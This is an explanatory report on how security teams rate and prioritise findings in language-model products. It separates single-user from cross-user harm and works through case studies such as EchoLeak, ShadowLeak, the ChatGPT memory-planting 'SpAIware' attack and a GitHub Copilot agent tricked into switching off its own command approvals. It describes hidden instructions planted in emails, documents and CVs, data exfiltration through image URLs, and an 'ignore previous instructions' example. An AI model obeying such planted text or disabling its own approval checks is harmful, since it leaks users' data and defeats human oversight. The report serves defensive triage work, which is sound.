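# Severity and remediation priority of security findings in language model products

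## What counts as a security finding in a language model product

Large language models are programs that predict text, and companies build them into chatbots, coding tools and office assistants. Users, testers and attackers regularly discover ways to make these products misbehave. A security finding is a reported way to make a deployed product behave against the interests of its operator (the company that runs it) or a user. Triage is the first review of a finding, in which a security team decides whether it is valid, how severe it is and who handles it.

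The definition is broad enough to cover both a customer who coaxes an insult out of a helpdesk chatbot and an outsider who reads a stranger's mail through an assistant, but it excludes ordinary model errors. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes a scenario in which a finance analyst asks an AI tool to summarise a page on what looks like a trusted news site. The link contains hidden instructions, which the tool adds to the model's input, and the resulting summary is misleading. This is a security finding because someone can cause the misleading summary on purpose. It would be a quality defect if the model had merely misread the page.

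### The parts of a product

The example here is an invented mail and calendar assistant that a software company sells to other companies. Its central component is the model, which takes in text and produces text. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about the assistant's task, its tone and what it should refuse. The system prompt, the user's messages and anything else the product adds go into the context window, the text that the model takes into account when it produces an answer.

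Much of that text comes from neither the operator nor the user. When someone asks about a contract, the product searches the mailbox and copies the matching messages and documents into the window, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The product's memory works similarly, keeping notes from earlier conversations and adding them to later ones.

Tools are functions that the product lets the model call, such as searching the mailbox, sending a message or deleting an appointment. The model only writes a request. The software around it carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model then produces the next step. A product that runs in this loop is an agent.

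A session is one conversation or login, and an account belongs to one person. A tenant is a customer organisation whose accounts run on the same servers as other customers' accounts. Ordinary software should keep sessions, accounts and tenants apart, because it can check an identity before it returns a record.

### Why a stranger's text can steer the model

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces many weaknesses of language model products to a design in which data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the mechanism. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the likeliest next token from the text so far. The system prompt, the user's question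 and a stranger's email form a single sequence, and the model has no separate place to hold any of it as data. In his example, a recruiter's tool scores CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

NIST likens the flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. David C considers the comparison dangerous because SQL injection can be fixed. Developers can send the command and the user's input to the database separately, and the database will then never run the input as a command. No equivalent exists for language models, and he thinks it quite possible that none ever will. Microsoft was more hopeful a year earlier. Ho's *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks* (2024) reported that the company expected newer model designs to improve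 matters. David C's view has held up better so far. The defences he lists (detecting attacks, training models to put instructions first, marking which text is data) all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one, so they make a successful attack less likely but still possible.

One proposal is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. For triage, this means a report has to show what the product allowed the model to do after it followed planted text. Models are already known to follow such text, so that alone doesn't distinguish one report from another.

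### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user prompt that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. NIST describes two broad ways to write one by hand. The first makes the model's goals conflict, for instance by demanding that every answer start with an agreeable phrase, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. The second puts the request in a form that the safety training didn't cover but the model can still handle, for instance by encoding it or translating it into a less common language. Most jailbreaks work for one or a few forbidden requests, while a universal jailbreak works for many different ones.

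Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in an email, a web page, a file or the result of a tool call. Ho calls direct attacks in general "jailbreaks", while NIST uses the term only for those that aim at forbidden output and has other names for other direct attacks, such as a user's attempt to extract the system prompt. NIST's narrower use is better for sorting reports, because getting an agent to misuse a database tool is quite different from getting it to swear.

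NIST points out that a third party, not the user, carries out indirect injection, and that the user is often the one harmed. Ho reports that Microsoft considers indirect attacks a greater risk than the better-known jailbreaks because they can give outsiders access to privileged information.

### Boundaries and what they protect

Security work has long measured harm to information by its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004) made these three properties the basis for classifying US government systems. Confidentiality means only authorised people see the information. Integrity means nobody alters or destroys it without authority. Availability means authorised people can reach it when they need it.

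Jailbreaks fit this scheme badly. A user who extracts forbidden instructions from the mail assistant may do so without reading or altering anyone's mail or interrupting the service. Any harm falls on people outside the product. NIST therefore adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, to its versions of the classic three. Older institutions have not added one. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's vulnerability database, states that a flaw should have an entry in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities, only if it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability.

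A security boundary is a line between parties or privileges that a product's vendor promises to enforce. Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows give the fullest published account of the idea, though they predate chatbots and do not cover AI products. Windows has boundaries between users and between login sessions, for example, so one user or session may not read or tamper with another's data without authorisation. Nothing counts as a boundary unless Microsoft has named it as one. Microsoft distinguishes boundaries from defence-in-depth features, which make attacks harder but have known limits. A reported flaw gets a security update if it violates the goal of a boundary or of a security feature that Microsoft has undertaken to service, and if it is severe enough. By default, a bypass of a defence-in-depth feature does not meet the first condition, because an attacker would still need another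 flaw to do damage.

Carried over to the mail assistant, the separation between two tenants is plainly a boundary, and so is the one between two colleagues' mailboxes. A sentence in the system prompt that tells the model to refuse certain topics looks much more like defence in depth, given that models enforce no boundary inside a prompt. Much of triage accordingly turns on whether an effect leaves the session of the person who caused it. (Some security writers say "trust boundary" for the same thing, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries, anyway?* notes.)

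### Severity, likelihood, risk and priority

Severity is how bad the consequences are if someone exploits a finding. Likelihood is how probable that is. Risk combines the two, and NIST's glossary defines it as typically a function of adverse impact and likelihood of occurrence. Remediation priority is the order in which a team works on its findings, which also depends on the resources each fix requires and how many people are available to make it.

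Suppose the mail assistant has two flaws. The first exposes whole mailboxes, but only through an add-on that one pilot customer has switched on, and it will take three weeks to repair. The second shows the titles of private appointments to any colleague who opens a shared calendar, which happens every day, and it can be repaired with one line of code. The mailbox flaw is far more severe, but the calendar flaw is far more likely to cause harm this week. A sensible team switches off the add-on and ships the one-line repair the same day, then starts the three-week repair the next. The less severe flaw gets a permanent fix first, although the severity of neither flaw has changed.

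People often confuse these terms, partly because of how the scoring systems work. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0 to 10 score for software flaws, measures severity. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) says CVSS "is not a measure of risk" and describes it as one factor in setting priorities. Many severity scales also include how easy a flaw is to exploit, so a team that multiplies such a score by its own estimate of likelihood counts ease of exploitation twice.

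### From report to fix

Findings come from several kinds of people. Internal red teams are employees who attack their own company's products. Penetration testers are specialists a company hires for a limited engagement. Bug bounty hunters are independent researchers who look for flaws in the hope of a reward for each valid one. Ordinary users find the rest by accident, often without knowing whether the behavior they found is a flaw or intended.

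Someone then reproduces the reported behaviour, judges what it threatens and routes the report to a team that can change the faulty part. Engineers repair that part, someone tests it again, and the researcher may get paid and publish. Routing is harder for AI products than for most software because, as NIST observes, different organisations often train the model, deploy it and build the application on top. The cause of a leaked email might be another company's model, a badly worded system prompt or a tool with too much access.

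Work piles up at these early steps, according to *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, an Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece that draws on a bounty platform's data. HackerOne (2026), which runs one of the large bounty platforms, found that for software findings of every kind, the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62 in two years, but the backlog of valid open reports grew by 131%. Security leaders in its survey estimated that validating one critical finding takes 30 hours on average.

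HackerOne reports that valid vulnerability reports for AI products rose 222% in two years, and that reports of leaked system prompts rose 557%. It publishes these growth rates without the number of AI reports behind them. The company also has a commercial interest in alarming figures, because it sells bug bounty programmes and AI red teaming, and it advertises the latter beside the 222%. Part of the rise reflects more programmes looking for AI vulnerabilities. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that the number of programmes with AI assets in scope had doubled over the same period, which leaves growth of about 60% per programme.

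Even this is uncertain. HackerOne (2025) had announced a 210% rise in AI vulnerability reports and, in a single year, a 270% rise in programmes covering AI. If the counts are comparable, reports barely grew in the following year and the number of programmes fell. It is more likely that the company counted differently, so its figures are credible evidence of growth but not of how much.

Reports about AI products are also easy to confuse with reports that people write using AI. Daniel Stenberg, founder of the widely used data transfer tool cURL, told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that poor submissions, many of which appeared to be machine-written, had worn out his security team. The share of valid reports fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025, and he closed his bounty programme. Those reports concerned conventional software, but people who triage findings about chatbots receive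 the same sort of reports.

### Six findings in one assistant

The mail and calendar assistant has six open findings. The letters carry no ranking.

- Finding A: a user talks the assistant into crude language, or into explaining something that it should decline to discuss but that any web search turns up. Only that user sees the answer.
- Finding B: a user gets the assistant to print its system prompt. This is rarely difficult. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts for certain models and datasets.
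- Finding C: a user has a universal jailbreak. It works on one forbidden request after another and unlocks expert-level help with cyberattacks. No other customer's data is involved.
- Finding D: an outsider sends an email with instructions in its text. The assistant reads the message in the course of its normal work, searches the victim's mailbox and sends what it finds to the outsider. The victim clicks on nothing, which makes the attack zero-click. NIST's taxonomy includes a close relative, in which a model inside an email client forwards messages to an attacker's inbox.
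- Finding E: someone shares a document that contains planted instructions. When the victim asks the assistant about the document, it offers to "tidy up" the calendar without naming what it will remove. The victim accepts, and the assistant deletes appointments.
- Finding F: to save time, the server keeps copies of recent conversations in a temporary store, or cache. A programming error leaves the customer's identity out of the lookup, and employees of one company see conversations from another. Nobody has to write a clever prompt, and the same bug could occur in a web shop.

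## Who is harmed: telling single-user from cross-user findings

A single-user finding is one whose effect inside the product stays in the session or account of the person who carries it out. A cross-user finding lets one person read, change or disrupt another person's data, session or account. Researchers tend to label their reports by technique ("jailbreak", "prompt injection"), and the technique doesn't settle whom a finding harms. Four questions, taken in order, usually do:

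1. Who supplies the malicious input? This is the person who wrote the text knowing what it would do, whatever keyboard or mailbox it later passes through. With a plain programming error the answer is "nobody".
2. Whose authority does the product act with? An assistant normally searches and sends with the permissions of the person who is logged in, while a server may work with the operator's own.
3. Whose data or account does the product expose, change or disrupt?
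4. Did that person agree? The agreement has to cover the effect itself. Clicking a link or accepting a vague offer is not enough.

A finding is single-user if it affects only the data and accounts of the person who supplied the input, and cross-user if it affects those of anyone else who did not agree to it. The questions about input and authority still come first, because a triager can often answer them from the report alone and because the answers show how the effect got from one person to another.

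In finding D, an outsider wrote the email, the assistant searched with the victim's permissions, and the victim's mailbox leaked, all without her agreement. In finding E, the victim said yes, but the offer didn't mention what the assistant would delete, so her answer doesn't count as agreement. Finding F has no attacker, so a triager who looked only for malicious input would wrongly reject it.

### Text and action

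Whether a product only displays text or also acts through a tool does not determine whom a finding harms. People tend to merge the two questions because the familiar single-user finding is a chatbot that produces forbidden text, and the familiar cross-user finding is an agent that sends someone's mail elsewhere. Finding F harms other customers through displayed text alone. Tool abuse can also be confined to one user. Aurascape (2025), a security company, found a way to misuse the temporary cloud workspace in which ChatGPT's Agent Mode runs code and browses the web. The company said the problem stayed inside short-lived virtual machines tied to one user's session and did not affect customer data. OpenAI patched it.

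| | Effect stays with the user who causes it | Effect reaches another person |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A (crude language), B (system prompt), C (universal jailbreak) | F (another company's conversations) |
| Action through a tool | None of the six; the Agent Mode flaw that Aurascape found | D (mailbox sent to an outsider), E (deleted appointments) |

The grid does not rank the findings. Finding C is in the same cell as finding A, although C could do far more damage, all of it outside the product. For findings in the bottom row, the harm also depends on what the operator allows each tool to do.

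### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a post from late 2024, covered more than 140 reports about the company's generative AI products. About one in six had led a product team to make a change, and Google had paid researchers over $50,000. Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from the programme from the start. They typically affect the user's own session, which makes their impact on users hard to assess. Duplicates are hard to identify, and the programme rewards only the first person to report a flaw. A model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be infeasible.

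The point about sessions is correct for harm inside the product. A user who talks a chatbot into swearing at him has lost nothing that the product promised to protect. But the point leaves out harm to people who may never use the product, such as the target of a cyberattack that finding C helped someone prepare.

Duplicates are also a real problem, but they don't affect severity. Two researchers with differently worded prompts may have found the same weakness, and Google has to pick one winner under its rule. Engineers fixing the weakness can instead group the prompts by the safeguard they defeat. Google did not treat the problem as permanent, and planned grants for selected researchers, partly to work out how to classify the impact of jailbreaks and recognise duplicates.

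Google's argument from infinite numbers would exclude far too much. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), OpenAI concedes that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved either, yet an attack that leaks a user's mailbox through a stranger's email is still treated as something to fix. To steal data, an attacker must both manipulate the model and have a way to send the data out, which engineers can block. A jailbreak that only produces text doesn't need that route, so the operator is left with filters and retraining. Google's argument is therefore about how much work a fix takes and how long it lasts. Those are good reasons to give some jailbreaks low priority, but they are poor measures of how much harm the jailbreaks do.

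Google conceded that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and said that it would keep reviewing the programme's scope.

### How a finding reaches other users

The most familiar way to harm another user is through hostile content that their assistant reads, as in findings D and E. eSecurity Planet describes ShadowLeak, an attack the security company Radware demonstrated in September 2025. An email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect sensitive information from the recipient's Gmail inbox and send it to the attacker's server. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) covers two more attacks from a single week in August. One extracted a password from an inbox through Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the other made xAI's Grok leak users' chats. The Grok attack still worked when the article appeared, although xAI had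 known of it since June.

An attacker doesn't need a server to receive the data. Willison (2025) relayed a demonstration against Atlassian software, which many companies use for support tickets. An outsider files a ticket containing instructions. When an employee asks an AI tool to process the ticket, the tool follows the instructions with the employee's internal privileges and copies internal data into the outsider's ticket.

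Text planted once in a source that many assistants draw on can affect everyone who asks a suitable question. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory from a security company, describes instructions placed in the comments under popular articles. If a victim asked ChatGPT to summarise such an article, the attacker could add entries to the victim's stored memories or extract the ones already there. Briefly's *Researchers Find ChatGPT Vulnerabilities That Let Attackers Trick AI Into Leaking Data* describes a variant in which the victim only had to ask an ordinary question about a website, because a search engine had already indexed the hostile text. Any employee or supplier who can add a file to a company's internal document index can plant text in the same way.

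Some attacks extract what other users typed without sending those users anything. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) summarises work by Wu and colleagues on servers that handle several customers' requests. Such a server saves computation by keeping intermediate results for text it has processed and reusing them when a later request begins with the same words, which makes the response faster. An attacker can therefore send guesses and time the responses. From a fast response, the attacker learns that somebody else recently sent the same words, and by repeating this can rebuild the other customer's prompt piece by piece. These are controlled demonstrations, and follow-on research proposes reusing results only within one customer's requests as a remedy.

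Isolation failures require no trickery. The server mixes up customers' data, perhaps because of a faulty cache, as in finding F, or a document search that should filter by customer but doesn't.

### Two isolation failures

In the best-known cross-user example, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on 20 March 2023 because some users could see the titles of other people's chats. The first message of a new conversation may also have been visible in some cases.

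The cause was a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI's servers used to fetch user information from a cache. The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache, and each connection worked like a pair of queues, one for requests and one for responses. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, the response stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection could receive it. The mismatch usually caused an error, but if the leftover data was of the expected type, one user received another user's information. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI changed its server in a way that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

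OpenAI later found that the bug might also have exposed payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The information included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI did not say how many subscribers this was, but it believed that very few people's data had reached a stranger, because someone had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those hours. The company patched the library and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it.

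Asana, which makes project management software, left data exposed for much longer. On 1 May 2025 it released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI assistants to other software. The server had a bug that could show a customer's information to users in other organisations. UpGuard (2025), a security company, reports that the bug appears to have been present from the first release. Asana found the bug on 4 June, 34 days after the release, took the server down and fixed the code. It told customers on 16 June. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) adds that the feature was optional and that Asana reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually.

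Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The data could include task details, comments and uploaded files, limited to what each MCP user had permission to see. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or looked at another organisation's data.

Both companies counted people whose information somebody could have seen, so their figures are upper limits on actual disclosure. Possible exposure is enough to classify these findings as cross-user, because each company had promised to keep its customers' data separate. Counting is harder when nobody knows whose data the files contain. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes a publicly accessible storage area at 302.ai, a company that resells access to other firms' models. It held 17.6 million files, including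 more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses. Cybernews could not say how many people were affected and had no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything.

Unlike ordinary software, a language model can invent a convincing medical record, so output that looks like another user's data may not be anyone's. Adam Uzonyi reported to OpenAI that ChatGPT had shown him what looked like another person's health data. The first reviewer closed the report as not reproducible. OpenAI later reopened it, said that an internal review had validated an underlying issue that occurred "only in narrow conditions", rated it P1 (critical) and paid $2,000. Uzonyi claims in a paper that the company confirmed the data as authentic, but the report's disclosure page includes a statement that OpenAI did not confirm this. There is still no public answer to whose data it was, if anyone's. An outsider can't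 settle that by repeating the prompt, so somebody with access to the server's records has to compare the output with real accounts.

### Hard cases

Sometimes the victim enters the attacker's text themselves. Willison's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes an early version of this trick. A website intercepted the copy command and added hidden instructions to whatever the visitor copied. When the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT, the instructions made it display a single-pixel image whose URL contained chat data, so the request for the image sent that data to the attacker's server. This is direct prompt injection in form, because the user enters the text, but it is still a cross-user finding because the attacker wrote the instructions and the visitor agreed only to paste the text they had selected.

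Check Point, a security company, has since found two more serious versions. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that one malicious prompt could make an ordinary conversation leak messages and uploaded files. The company's September finding combined a planted prompt with an isolation failure. ChatGPT runs code in containers, environments that are meant to be sealed off from each other. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that every container could attach notes to entries on one internal software package server, and that containers belonging to other accounts could read those notes. The attacker left a command there. Once the victim had pasted the prompt, opened a shared chat or used a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT configured by another user), the next ordinary message made ChatGPT fetch the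 command, read the victim's connected Gmail account and leave the results for the attacker. OpenAI has since shut down the package server.

How much the victim has to do affects how likely such an attack is. Persuading someone to paste a strange prompt is harder than sending an email that the assistant reads by itself, and getting them to click a link falls somewhere in between. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, which rates its finding High, describes a link that put the attacker's prompt into the chat and submitted it as soon as the victim clicked.

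A finding confined to one account can also expose the user's data to someone else. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a post about custom GPTs, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that all the GPTs one person used shared a single container, so one GPT could read and overwrite files the user had given to another. A stranger might have built the GPT that read the files, and could then receive data the user had never chosen to share with them. OpenAI fixed the problem in May 2024.

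Shared workspaces make consent harder to judge. If an assistant shows an employee a file from a folder she could already open, nobody has crossed an access boundary, even if the file's owner is surprised. An outsider who uses her access, however, has crossed one. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026) describes a link that could set up an attacker's agent inside a company, with an employee's access and the agent's approval steps switched off. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June 2026. Even if the employee had knowingly approved such an agent, she could have consented only for herself, and the colleagues whose files she can open would still be victims.

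In July 2026, search engines listed conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had shared by link. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* counted at least 200, while The Decoder's *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines* reported thousands and noted that OpenAI had made the same mistake a year earlier. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found that two settings conflicted on 27 July. One told search engines not to open the shared pages, so they could not read the other, which told them not to list the pages. The article could not establish whether both settings had been in place when the chats first appeared in search results.

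Anthropic maintained that a link to a shared chat turns up in search results only if somebody posts it where search engines can find it. In Business Standard's *Why publicly shared AI chats can become privacy nightmare for enterprises*, an engineering director at the security company Sophos said there had been no exploit and no attacker, but he blamed design and default settings, not the users. His argument is stronger, because agreeing that people who receive a link may read the chat doesn't mean agreeing to have it listed in Google. This is therefore a cross-user privacy finding, although it is less urgent than a leak of chats that nobody chose to share.

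A shared chat can also harm the person who opens it, which makes the finding clearly cross-user. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* reports a flaw in which opening a public ChatGPT conversation ran an attacker's script in the viewer's logged-in session. The script could steal the viewer's private chats and act in their name. OpenAI raised the report's severity to critical within three days and fixed the flaw within eight. OSV's *CVE-2026-70492* (2026) records a similar flaw in Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations run on their own servers, where a malformed formula in a message could carry the attacker's script.

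The operator can also be the victim. SecurityWeek reported that a researcher had made ChatGPT query an internal address in Microsoft's Azure cloud that issues the credentials a program uses to identify itself. With ChatGPT's credentials, he could have gained access to the cloud infrastructure OpenAI runs on. OpenAI rated the finding high severity, but he accessed no other customer's account, so a triager who thought only about users might have filed it as single-user. Finding B also affects the operator, but it discloses only a set of instructions. It makes sense to record harm to the operator separately, because the grid alone would put both findings on the same side.

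### The ChatGPT memory report

One of the best-documented cases, whose classification was disputed, is Rehberger's May 2024 report to OpenAI that other people's content could write false memories into ChatGPT, which would then use them in later conversations. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, his post about hacking memories, describes the attack. When a user referred to a Google document in a chat, ChatGPT turned each bullet point in it into a memory. A simple injection could also delete all of the user's memories. Web pages worked less reliably because ChatGPT at first would not call the memory tool after reading one. Rehberger got around this a few times with prompting tricks, such as asking for an image and a memory together. Such a trick would look like a harmless jailbreak if a user tried it in their own session, but here it was part of an attack on someone else.

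OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that the flaw clearly damaged the integrity of the stored memories and of all later conversations. The answers to the four questions support his view: a stranger wrote the document, ChatGPT acted with the user's authority, the user's memories changed, and the user had not agreed. In OpenAI's defence, the first demonstrations took no data from anyone, and ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice that an attentive user could follow to delete the entry. Those facts lower the severity, but the report still describes a cross-user finding, not a model behaviour issue.

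In June, Rehberger submitted a complete attack, which he explains in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to put the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies into the address of an invisible image. Each time the macOS app loaded the image, it sent the text to his server, and this continued in every new conversation. OpenAI released a fix in September 2024.

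The timeline in Embrace The Red indicates that OpenAI's September fix stopped data leaks through images in the macOS app but left the memory flaw in place. Rehberger had first reported such leaks in April 2023, more than a year before the memory report. OpenAI blocked them in the web version that December, but the macOS app later shipped without the protection. After the September fix, web pages and documents could still write memories, as Rehberger stressed at the time, so the fix doesn't show that stolen data persuaded OpenAI to take the memory flaw seriously.

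Tenable contacted OpenAI in December 2024 about its own method for planting and extracting memories, and Tenable's advisory listed no fix. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bounty programme, for safety and abuse problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). A report like Rehberger's first one might now qualify for that programme, even if the triager made the same decision again.

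## How tools and permissions raise the stakes

The same planted instruction can make a model write a bad summary in one product and delete all of a user's email in another. The model makes the same mistake in both cases by following instructions a stranger wrote, but the harm differs because of the tools the operator connected to the model and the permissions those tools have.

The model is then a confused deputy. An outsider can use its authority because access checks apply to the program that makes a request, not to whoever prompted it. In finding D, the mail server receives a search request from the victim's assistant, correctly confirms that the victim may read her own mailbox, and returns the messages. The outsider never logs in or breaks a permission rule, and nothing in the request shows that a stranger's email started it.

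Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, compares the model to a suid program, a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. Programmers try to give such a program one narrow job, because any input that diverts it gives the wrong person the owner's privileges. An AI assistant has no narrow job, since its purpose is to act on the text it receives. Ravia, who heads the research team that found EchoLeak, uses the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent.

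A product can have a severe security finding even if engineers check every permission and find each one correct. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that a valid credential lets an agent into a system but does not authorise everything the agent could do there.

### Finding the worst reachable outcome

A researcher's demonstration is usually milder than what an attacker would do. Someone who can run any program on a victim's computer opens the calculator to prove it, and someone who can read a whole mailbox takes one message from a test account. The triager has to work out how far the same route could lead. That takes six lists:

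1. Untrusted inputs: all the text that an outsider can write and the model may read, such as emails, invitations, shared documents, web pages, tool results and stored memories.
2. Readable data: everything the assistant's permissions cover, not just what the demonstration took.
3. Possible actions: sending, deleting, paying and running code, but also quieter ones such as changing a settings file or displaying an image from an outside server.
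4. Identity: whether the assistant acts as one user or through an operator's account that can reach many users.
5. Approvals: which actions wait for a decision that the model can't make or influence.
6. Reversibility: which effects somebody can undo, and whether anyone would notice in time.

The triager then traces each untrusted input to every action it can reach without approval, and notes the data and authority available along the way. The worst result is close to what OpenAI calls the maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before it meets another independent decision. Tools need checking both individually and in combination, because an agent that can read customer records and send messages could disclose those records, even though each action is routine on its own.

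| | Finding D | Finding E |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | An email from anyone | A shared document |
| Readable data | The whole mailbox | The calendar |
| Action | Search and send mail | Delete appointments |
| Identity | The victim's | The victim's |
| Approval | None | A vague offer in the chat |
| Can someone undo it? | No | Yes, if the calendar keeps deleted entries and the victim notices |
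| Worst outcome | A stranger has the victim's mail, including links that reset her other passwords | An empty calendar and missed meetings |

The last row gives severity, and the rows above it mostly explain how an attacker reaches that outcome. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) separates the two more formally, using a model of a healthcare assistant and dividing each attack into preconditions, execution and impact. It bases impact on the attacker's final goal and likelihood on the steps leading to it. It also separates defences that make an attack harder from defences that limit the damage. With a better injection filter, attacks using finding D would succeed less often, but each success would still give the attacker the whole mailbox. Restricting the assistant's search to the past week's mail would reduce how much each successful attack could take.

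A triager who uses the procedure carelessly will rate every report critical, because almost any access leads to disaster if one assumes enough further flaws. It is safer to count only steps that someone has demonstrated or that the product's documented permissions allow, and to record the rest as assumptions.

Some outcomes are also harder to detect. In the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, the agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the victim's browser and her employer's monitoring of its own computers might have shown nothing.

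### EchoLeak: from an email to a leak

EchoLeak, registered as CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) reports some remediation work in April, before a full fix was ready. Microsoft repaired its servers in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral describe the patches as "emergency" ones, although the repair took about four months.

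The untrusted input was an ordinary email that any outsider could send. Copilot was open only to employees, but it searched their mailboxes, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats for material relevant to each question. The hostile email sat in the mailbox until an employee asked Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover. The researchers made this more likely by writing a long email that touched on many common office subjects. Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions, but the email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the filter let it through.

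Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attack used the answer on the employee's screen to get data out. The planted text made Copilot place sensitive information inside a web address in that answer, the same method Rehberger had used in ChatGPT. A triager who listed only Copilot's obvious tools might have missed this route.

The researchers gradually reduced what the victim had to do. In their first version, the employee had to click a link. They then had Copilot display an image, which a browser loads automatically, but Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites. One approved Microsoft service would forward the image request if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. Another, belonging to Teams, forwarded it without any invitation, which made the attack zero-click.

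All these versions could expose the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved or loaded for the conversation, but they differed in how likely they were to succeed. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. There too, a hostile email made Copilot search the inbox, but the victim had to click a link before any data leaked.

Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to steal data from a production system. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He is right about the mechanism, and "weaponised" is too strong for a flaw with no known victim. EchoLeak was new because it needed no click from the user and, as far as Ravia knows, no administrator's setting could have prevented it.

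Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, although NVD's own numerical score was lower. Customers did not need to install anything.

### GitHub Copilot: from a file to the whole computer

The GitHub Copilot flaw of the same summer, CVE-2025-53773, led to a different kind of harm. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that, in agent mode, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. The untrusted input could be a comment in someone else's code, a web page, a reported issue or the result of a tool call.

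Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes an agent that needed the developer's approval to run a command but not to write to a file in the project folder. One file in that folder could hold a setting that switched off all confirmations, so planted text could make the agent change the setting and then run any command without approval. The demonstration opened a calculator. At worst, an attacker could take full control of the computer, and a hostile program could also plant the same instructions in the developer's other projects and spread to colleagues.

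The triager should not count an approval requirement as a control if the agent can rewrite it, even if it covers every dangerous action, because it is not independent of the agent. The same applies when the agent can edit its own list of permitted commands, add new tools or change another agent's configuration.

Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025 and learned some weeks later that Microsoft was already tracking it. Microsoft fixed it in the August updates. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's ratings, which list the flaw as "Important", not exploited and less likely to be exploited. The official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which rates the technical impact as total and says attackers could not automate exploitation.

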